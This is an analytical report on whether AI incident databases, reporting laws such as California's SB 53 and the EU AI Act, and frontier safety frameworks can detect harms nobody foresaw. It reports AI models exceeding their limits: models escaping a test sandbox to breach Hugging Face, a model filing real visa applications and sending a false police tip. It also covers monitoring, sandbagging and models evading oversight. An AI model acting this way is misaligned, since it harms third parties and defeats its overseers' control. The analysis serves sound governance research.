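Delusions linked to chatbots still have no category of their own in these systems. "Psychological harm" is much broader, so a rise in it could come from something else, such as pornographic deepfakes. The tracker's users can narrow the search by selecting both psychological harm and the overreliance subdomain, which works if the model has applied that subdomain consistently.

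Journalists and a psychiatrist noticed the harm without using any taxonomy, and the Belgian case was in the database all along. But without a category for such cases, nobody could use the classified data to see whether they were becoming more common.

### Rereading 499 incidents

A more direct way to test a taxonomy is to read many incidents and see what doesn't fit. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, did this with 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They began with a combined list of harms from two earlier taxonomies, one of which was *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met to settle their disagreements. They could change the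 list as they went.

Li and colleagues had to change their taxonomy in several places. Older taxonomies treated violation of privacy as a single harm, so they created a broader category for privacy and security and filled it with more detailed harms from other research. They also named a harm they had not seen in the earlier literature, "overburdening ecosystems". In this case, several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors closed the online submission forms. The immediate victims were the editors who had to read the submissions, but an annotator in a hurry might have filed the case under AI's long-term effects on human creativity, which earlier authors had written about.

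The booking assistants similarly overload clinics with requests for appointments that the assistants' owners don't need. The new category covers only places meant for human productivity or creativity, so a clinic's appointment book would not quite fit. Still, an annotator who knew about the magazines would be better prepared to recognise the problem.

The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories, and one of those harms is wholly new. This suggests that the older taxonomies covered most of what reaches the public databases. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that gradual harms such as psychological addiction rarely reach those databases. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe, so they could have dropped a mild new harm that occurred alongside two serious familiar ones.

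The list of causes needed more work. Li and colleagues started from a taxonomy designed to describe engineering failures. It had no category for people who deliberately use a working system to hurt others, so they added a group of failures related to use. These turned up in 301 of the 499 incidents. Anyone who had classified the incidents with the original taxonomy would have had no proper category for the most common kind of cause.

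They also split the old category of "implementation failures" into three. One of the three was hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and they found 56 incidents of it. The older scheme would have grouped these incidents with quite different faults under "implementation failures".

The study also shows why a broad category can mislead. In its category for psychological harm, the most frequent cause was malicious use, mostly the creation of pornographic images of people without their knowledge. A reader who saw only the category's total would learn almost nothing about delusions.

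### Stable categories or current ones

Li and colleagues could revise their categories freely because their study was a one-off. Revision is harder for a database that tracks trends. If the categories stay the same, analysts can compare 2023 with 2026, but new harms end up in old categories or in "other". If the categories change, an apparent rise or fall may be due to the new definitions. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the related problem that categories covering every possible incident may be too broad to be informative.

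Giving up on categories would create its own problems. Mylius told Booth that the lack of a comprehensive structure in the AI Incident Database made patterns across the whole dataset "very, very difficult to see". *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* quotes a United Nations advisory body that called a list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", but it still defends taxonomies, because clear names for harms help citizens to report violations and journalists to investigate them. A new category may therefore encourage people to send in reports that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so a rise in reports after a category is introduced may partly reflect its introduction.

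Language models make the choice easier. When the tracker adopted its new severity scale in June 2025, the software reclassified every incident, so old and new records followed the same rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the current total as 1,600 incidents. A complete revision would take 3,200 model calls at two per incident, as in Mylius's original design, whereas CSET's annotators needed two years for fewer than 300 incidents.

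This seems the best available answer for a harm that somebody has already named, but the software can apply a new category only after a person has proposed it. It also can't recover details that nobody wrote down. A reporter who wrote about a suicide in 2023, for example, may not have asked whether the person had delusions. And results may change when the developers switch to a newer model, even if the categories stay the same.

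The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies at once, so it doesn't have to choose between old and new categories. Its paper *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* explains that people can reasonably classify the same incident differently. Contributors can add a new taxonomy while the old one stays in place for comparison. An incident that fits badly in one taxonomy may fit well in another. A pornographic deepfake, for example, involves no technical failure to record under GMF, but it clearly belongs in the MIT taxonomy's domain for malicious use.

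This works well only if the taxonomies cover the same incidents, and often they do not. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy on the database had been applied to every incident, although the MIT tracker classifies the full set on its own site.

The rules for new taxonomies may also favour established harms. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) gives preference to taxonomies that contributors have already applied to the relevant incidents and will keep applying to new ones. Categories should also correspond to incidents or hazards already in the database. These rules are sensible protections against speculative or abandoned schemes. But a category for harm caused collectively by many well-behaved assistants would need examples in the database first, and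 annotators would probably have filed those examples under something else.

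## Do incident reporting laws cover events nobody foresaw?

Public databases depend on someone choosing to publish what happened. A reporting law can require companies to disclose failures that would otherwise stay internal, including ones no journalist has heard of. But a company can obey such a law only if it knows which events count, so legislators have to write a trigger, a description of the events that companies must report, before those events happen.

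An incident reporting law can require a report when harm occurs, when a listed kind of event occurs, or when risk increases. A law that requires a report whenever an AI system causes a death can cover causes nobody foresaw, but the report comes after the death. A law that lists events such as "theft of a model" can produce a report before anyone gets hurt, though only for events on the list. A law that requires reports of increased risk can cover any kind of event before it causes harm, provided that someone at the company recognises the risk.

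### What companies must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, has four parts, and an event needs to meet only one of them.

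An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers replaced that definition with California's in the final amendments. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

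In the table, "weights" are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has the model.

| Trigger | What has to happen | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, leads to death or bodily injury | A listed event plus harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE: catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm | Harm from a listed kind of act |
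| SB 53 and RAISE: loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | A listed event plus harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE: deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | A listed event plus raised risk |
| EU AI Act | An AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Harm, with breaches of rights as a partial exception |
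| EU code of practice | The same events, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Harm or a listed event |

Two of the four kinds of reportable incident in *California SB 53* (2025) depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

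The EU's wording is broader but harder to apply. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that before a company could report a breach of fundamental rights, it would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data.

California also accepts reports from members of the public. According to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, a legal publisher, a report must give the date of the event, a short description, whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who has seen a new kind of event may be able to describe it but unable to explain why it qualifies.

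### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported a security incident. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Two models had left their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found in its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally.

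OpenAI's staff at first understood the event mainly as a security problem because it involved a break-in. They later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. The first description was true, but it put a new kind of event into an old category, even though OpenAI had the best evidence. An investigator who treats such an event as a break-in will ask how the model got in, but may not ask why it broke in while taking a test.

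California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording may explain their conclusion.

The provision on model weights requires death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. Gomez and colleagues cite a version of this provision, in section 1107 of the law, that also covers property damage. But the damage must still result from someone gaining access to a frontier model's weights, whereas OpenAI describes a compromise of Hugging Face's platform.

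The catastrophe provision comes closer to covering the breach, because its list of acts includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. But the breach did not meet the provision's threshold of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property.

"Loss of control" is probably the plainest description of what happened. However, this limb also requires death or bodily injury.

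The deception category is the hardest to rule out, and Gomez and colleagues find that it is the only one of the four that does not require confirmed harm. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, and a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, so this exemption probably would not have applied. Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, and experts could easily dispute whether it did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) refers to a breakout by OpenAI's agents that had gone on for months before the hack. If the agents concealed it from OpenAI, the officials' conclusion seems less certain.

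The breach is therefore a weaker example of an unforeseen event than it may seem. SB 53 already addresses cyberattacks by unsupervised models, loss of control and deception of developers, but it requires reporting only when the consequences are severe or the deception has a particular significance. The case is good evidence that the law leaves out near misses and less serious harm, but not of how it handles events that nobody imagined.

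OpenAI notified EU authorities, possibly because the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, though a company can also notify a regulator voluntarily. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. So a regulator may know about a new kind of event that other companies still cannot recognise.

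### Twenty visa applications

A second event from 2026 tests the laws better, because it does not closely resemble anything on California's list. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), one dated from May and 19 from August. The official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

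Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases into four categories, including one for submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. It does not name the agencies or describe the visa forms. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. The White House task force on advanced AI, by contrast, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

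SB 53 would not cover the applications under either description. Nobody died or was injured, and the incident was far smaller than a catastrophe. The model may have misled the State Department, but the law's deception provision covers only deception of the developer. New York's law would not cover the applications either. If the website had belonged to an EU government, the event would probably still not have counted as a serious incident, because the applications caused no serious harm and the form was open to the public.

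The incident would still have been worth reporting, because a model that uses the real version of a system when a practice version fails might do the same with a payment, a prescription or a court filing. The visa applications gave warning of this while doing little harm, and reporting triggers based on harm exclude such warnings almost by design.

A legal deadline also cannot help until someone notices the event. According to the task force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, roughly four months after the first application. In another case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

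### Harm that is not one incident

Gomez and colleagues built a broader set of criteria and checked whether it would have led to escalation in each of ten incidents, at which step, and on what evidence. Unlike most of the legal triggers, their framework escalates some events before any harm occurs, including loss of developer control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. It also covers near misses and lets an assessor consider several incidents with the same root cause together.

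The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. It immediately escalated a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers describe as a near miss, so even criteria written with near misses in mind can exclude one. The test also could not show how the criteria would handle an unfamiliar kind of event, because the researchers chose incidents that somebody had already noticed and described.

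Reporting rules that treat each incident separately can miss harm that builds up. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would meet the framework's threshold for escalation, and the researchers could identify this case only because the framework let them assess many conversations as a group. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. However, combining incidents helps only once someone suspects a link, as in drug safety.

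For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose escalation when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. They acknowledge that companies must first agree on categories for what they measure. The proposal is therefore useful for harms to chatbot users' mental health, which now have several names, but not for harms that nobody has yet identified as a category.

Harm from the booking assistants that fill a city's clinics would also be difficult to report. Fifteen patients were harmed, which is too few to count as a catastrophe under California's law, and booking an appointment is not one of the acts listed in its catastrophe provision. The EU definition is more likely to cover the case, because serious harm to one person's health is enough and the AI system may cause it indirectly. However, the company behind an assistant sees only successful bookings and has no reason to know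 that the harmed patients exist.

### Attempts to widen the triggers

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means the requirement would apply before any harm occurred.

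The wording closely describes the Hugging Face breach. It would not cover the visa applications, most of which an Anthropic model submitted in the same month, because a public form has no security controls to bypass and the model took no confidential information. Adding each new kind of event to the law after it happens is reasonable, but the law will then always come too late for the first case.

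GovAI's brief of 18 September goes further, with seven recommendations. Two would widen the triggers, by covering near misses and by covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five concern what happens around a report:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent
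- rules on which data developers must preserve
- trial "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage candid, early reports
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons

GovAI points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. Requiring reports of near misses would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which came close to meeting several parts of California's definition of a reportable incident. It might not have covered the visa applications, because if the law keeps its present list of harms, an event that resembles none of them would not count as a near miss.

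In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the federal task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." This requirement is about as broad as it could be, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

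The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a more careful definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The event need not harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. This seems right, because the instruction to use a practice form implied that the real one was off limits.

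This definition is the most open, because it compares an agent's behaviour with its instructions instead of a list of harms. It can therefore cover an action nobody has thought of, as long as somebody can see that the agent was not supposed to do it. But it would not cover the booking assistants or most of the chatbots that agreed with deluded users, because they did what their owners wanted. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, so a danger nobody could have foreseen would count only if it was imminent.

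NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to incidents and sharing information about them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make some reporting mandatory. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's deception trigger covers only behaviour outside designed evaluations, as in California, and its strongest powers apply only above thresholds of about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

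SB 53 still needed work in November. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law is meant to give policymakers evidence about AI risks, so that they neither lock in bad rules too early nor act too late. They write that California must still ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort what it receives. Despite its purpose, the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, which was probably among the most informative events of the law's first year.

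### How wide should a trigger be?

Supporters of narrow triggers can argue that they provide legal certainty. A company's lawyers can tell whether more than 50 people have been killed or seriously injured, but not whether an event is "significant" or "strange". SB 53 was also written cautiously because Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as narrower, with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, told Pho that the governor should have accepted SB 1047.

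A broad reporting rule could also produce more reports than officials can read. Suppose ten developers each run 10 million agent tasks a month, and an agent exceeds its instructions in one task in 100,000. A rule that covered every such case would produce 1,000 reports a month. If two of them showed a new kind of failure, officials would have to find those two among 998 others, many of which would describe agents doing slightly more than their users had asked. Without enough people to read them, reports would go unread in government, as those filed under "other" do at companies.

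Penalties also have to be fair. It is reasonable to fine a company for hiding a death, but less so for failing to see why an odd event mattered when nobody else had seen it either. Companies that feared such fines might report everything, or avoid investigating odd events closely. Hoefer adds that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

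The argument for wider triggers is that reports are meant to help people learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists discovering new risks as one use of reports. The visa application looks like a glitch on its own, but officials who had also read about the false police tip might recognise a general tendency to take practice tasks into the real world. They would need both reports to see this, and neither event would have met California's threshold.

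Wider reporting would still leave officials unsure what the reports mean. According to the forum post on the FRONTIER Act, reports of escapes could decline because developers had trained models not to attempt escape, or because models had learned to attempt it only when nobody was watching. The reports alone would not show which explanation was right.

On balance, the arguments for narrow triggers are good reasons to limit fines but weak reasons to limit what gets reported. Legislators could keep strict penalties for failing to report clear and severe events, and ask for brief, protected reports of a much wider range. The federal process has so far gone to the opposite extreme from California, demanding almost everything and stating no penalty. Drug law requires companies to report serious reactions faster if they are unexpected, but neither California's definition nor the EU's makes this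 distinction.

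## Do capability trackers notice abilities nobody tested for?

Reporting laws apply once something has gone wrong. Capability trackers should warn earlier, because developers test what a model can do before it has hurt anyone. The largest AI companies describe their trackers in published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, found that twelve companies had such a framework before the 2026 revisions.

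### From a listed ability to a safeguard

The people who write a framework start with an area where AI could contribute to a disaster, such as biological weapons. They work out how the disaster could happen (the threat model) and, from that, what an AI model would have to be able to do to contribute (the threshold). They then design tests to measure how close a model is to the threshold, and decide which safeguards the company needs once a model reaches it.

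Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger. Those for biological weapons include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. These tests can miss even a listed ability, because a better prompt or tool may bring out more than the testers saw. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

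The company's Astra model shows the process working. After OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had described a very similar ability in December 2023, so its testers knew what to look for.

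Crossing a threshold does not always trigger a fixed response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

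### Three companies, three lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow the same broad plan as OpenAI's framework, but the three companies list different areas.

| Framework | Areas with thresholds | How the list can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | A capability must meet five criteria; the company reviews the list periodically or when it learns something significant |
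| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI systems; automated research | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Staff keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks, and review the framework at least once a year |

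OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track cyberattacks, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported. If a model turned out to be unusually good at changing people's beliefs, only Google DeepMind of the three would have a threshold for this ability.

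Legal duties have since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU code of practice, covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its severity threshold is about the same as in California's law and far lower than in OpenAI's main framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

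Google DeepMind is the most explicit about how it treats a model that reaches none of the listed levels. It deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning is sound only if the list is complete, because under the framework a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has listed gets the same result as a harmless one. The company also has other safety practices for other risks, and it monitors models after release.

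### How an ability gets onto the list

OpenAI has published the most detailed conditions. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the level of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
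- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

These rules are sensible for deciding where to spend a limited testing budget, but the first two require someone to have imagined the danger and worked out how to measure it, so a novel category cannot meet them. The last one also tends to exclude harms that build up slowly. Delusions linked to chatbots would probably fail it, since they develop over weeks and a company can change a model's behaviour in the meantime. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being, but outside this framework.

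OpenAI keeps a second list, called research categories, for abilities that don't meet the criteria for its main list. The five categories are: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. The company has committed to developing threat models and tests for these, and could move them to the main list later. The research list is useful for abilities that people have identified but don't yet understand well, but it can't include an ability that nobody has identified.

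Anthropic recognised part of this problem in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It explained that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks" and that its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. They could use new evidence to do so, but the thresholds were still a fixed list.

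The current policy goes a little further. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain how the company chose the catastrophic risks it assesses, so outsiders can dispute the selection. For some reports the company must also bring in external reviewers, who are asked whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". Reviewers could still object that a risk is missing, but they aren't specifically asked to look for one.

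Google DeepMind searches for new areas using internal risk taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the April 2026 revision but criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgment, with little external accountability. This matters more for new areas than for old ones, because outsiders who doubt a test result can ask to see the test, but they have nothing to examine if the company privately considered an area and rejected it.

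### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, but OpenAI conceded that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements, with a dedicated workstream. It promised to monitor misuse, follow new research and continually ask whether it needed another category.

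The framework also required the Preparedness team to watch for unknown unknowns and argue for new categories in its monthly report. A proposal had to include the suggested new text and the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group would assess the proposal, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster review.

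The sample scorecard in OpenAI's framework had a row for unknown unknowns alongside the four named areas, with "Low" filled in as an illustration. OpenAI gave examples of tests for each named area, from hacking contests to attempts at buying server space, but none for unknown unknowns, and it is hard to see what such a test could be. A real rating of "Low" would have meant only that nobody had found anything yet, but readers could easily have mistaken it for evidence of safety.

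The main text of the 2025 version does not mention unknown unknowns or assign anyone to look for them. OpenAI split the old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement on the main list and moving other parts to the research list, where it also put nuclear and radiological weapons. It kept a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts, and it still reviews its categories. Losing the scorecard row did little harm, but there is also no longer a named team with a duty to propose new categories. This is more serious because a general commitment to review the list can lapse without anyone noticing.

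According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company denies. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The changes OpenAI announced that month strengthened monitoring, alignment and security. Better monitoring may well turn up unfamiliar behaviour, but OpenAI did not announce a return to the 2023 search.

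### General progress on a single scale

Some trackers measure overall ability instead of particular dangers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale. This solves a practical problem, since old benchmarks become too easy and new models often skip them. A common way to build such a scale is to assume that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

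expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Its score rises towards 100% as its ability exceeds the difficulty by more, and a larger value of a makes the rise steeper. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models' ratings can then be compared even if the models took different tests, provided that other models link those tests.

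An ability that no benchmark measures does not affect this calculation. Two models with identical scores get the same rating even if only one of them can talk lonely people into handing over their savings.

Adding a relevant benchmark may still not make a new ability visible in a tracker's overall score. If a new model raises its score on one test from 10% to 90% and matches its predecessor on the rest, a simpler index that averages 40 test scores rises by only two points, which looks like ordinary progress. An analyst would have to look at the separate scores to see the jump. The single-scale model has the same weakness because it treats a surprising result on one benchmark largely as error.

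A company can still use an index to decide when to look more closely. Abilities often improve together, so a large jump in the general score is a reason to suspect that unlisted abilities have changed too. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment. But an ability that barely affects those benchmarks may not prompt a full assessment.

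Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' worth of progress in one year, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. An aggregate measure suits this threshold because the concern is the overall speed of progress. But Anthropic revised the definition in both April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

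### A hacking test that left its test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a hacking test that was not designed to measure such behaviour. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to see the full extent of the risk.

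A score on the hacking tasks would have shown how capable the models were, but not that they would attack an uninvolved company while working on them. The public first learned of the breach from the victim, about a week before OpenAI named its own models as the cause.

At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. For models above a certain level of capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems to investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for an activity by roughly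 20%.

OpenAI had already warned in its April 2025 framework that models able to bypass sandboxing, the isolation of a test environment, could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. "Undermining safeguards" was also already a research category. So the case is better evidence that a company can miss a danger it has already described than that OpenAI's list of risks was incomplete. It also suggests that watching what models do during a test can reveal things that their scores do not.

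Once one company describes a behaviour, others know what to look for in their own records. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

### Tests without a fixed target

Open-ended testing is meant to find unexpected behaviour before it harms anyone. The EU code of practice calls for tests that look for such behaviour. SaferAI, a nonprofit, includes open-ended red teaming in its AI risk management framework.

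In ordinary red teaming, testers have a goal, such as getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In an open-ended exercise, they might instead have a few weeks with a model and some tools, and instructions to write down anything that surprises them. Someone then has to decide whether each surprise is a curiosity, an instance of a known risk, or a sign of a new one.

What testers find depends partly on their backgrounds. Security specialists tend to find security problems. Someone who has run a clinic's front desk might think to have fifty booking assistants use the same appointment book at once, which would reveal a problem that no test of a single assistant could, however long it ran.

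People are slow and expensive, so some researchers have handed the search to AI. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, assign one model the role of scientist and another the role of subject. The method has three main steps:

1. The scientist model proposes open-ended tasks that probe what the subject can do.
2. The subject model attempts the tasks.
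3. A model scores the attempts automatically, and the successes and failures build up a picture of the subject's abilities.

The same model can be both the scientist and the subject. Lu and colleagues tried the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They report that it revealed thousands of capabilities, along with surprising failures, and that a single team of people would have struggled to find them all. They also surveyed people to check the automated scoring and found high agreement.

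This is a real advance over a fixed benchmark because nobody has to write the tasks beforehand. The agreement with people supports the scores, but only on whether the subject succeeded at tasks the scientist had already proposed. The surveys don't measure how many important tasks the scientist never proposed, so they give evidence about the method's precision but not its recall.

The gaps could be large. Models learn from much the same text, so a scientist model may overlook what its subject's developers overlooked, especially when it examines itself. A subject could also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, as it could on an ordinary test. Tasks that test one model at a time will also miss harm that arises only when many models interact. But models have improved greatly since early 2025, and a more capable scientist should be able to invent tasks that the original ones could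 not.

### When is an open-ended test finished?

A manager deciding whether to release a model might object that open-ended tests have no natural end and no pass mark. With a fixed test, the company can compare the score with a threshold and act on the result. Testers who find nothing in an open-ended exercise can't tell whether the model is safe or they failed to try the right things. If they found 3,000 new abilities, reading about each one for ten minutes would take 500 hours.

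Because the requirement has no pass mark, a company can also meet it with very little testing. It could give two employees an afternoon with a model and truthfully report that it had carried out open-ended red teaming. A rival that spent three months would probably find more problems and might look worse as a result.

Fixed tests are less decisive than they appear. OpenAI bases its decisions about thresholds on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and Google DeepMind can adjust an alert threshold if it concludes that a model is still far from a dangerous level. Both companies could use the results of an open-ended exercise as further evidence in these decisions.

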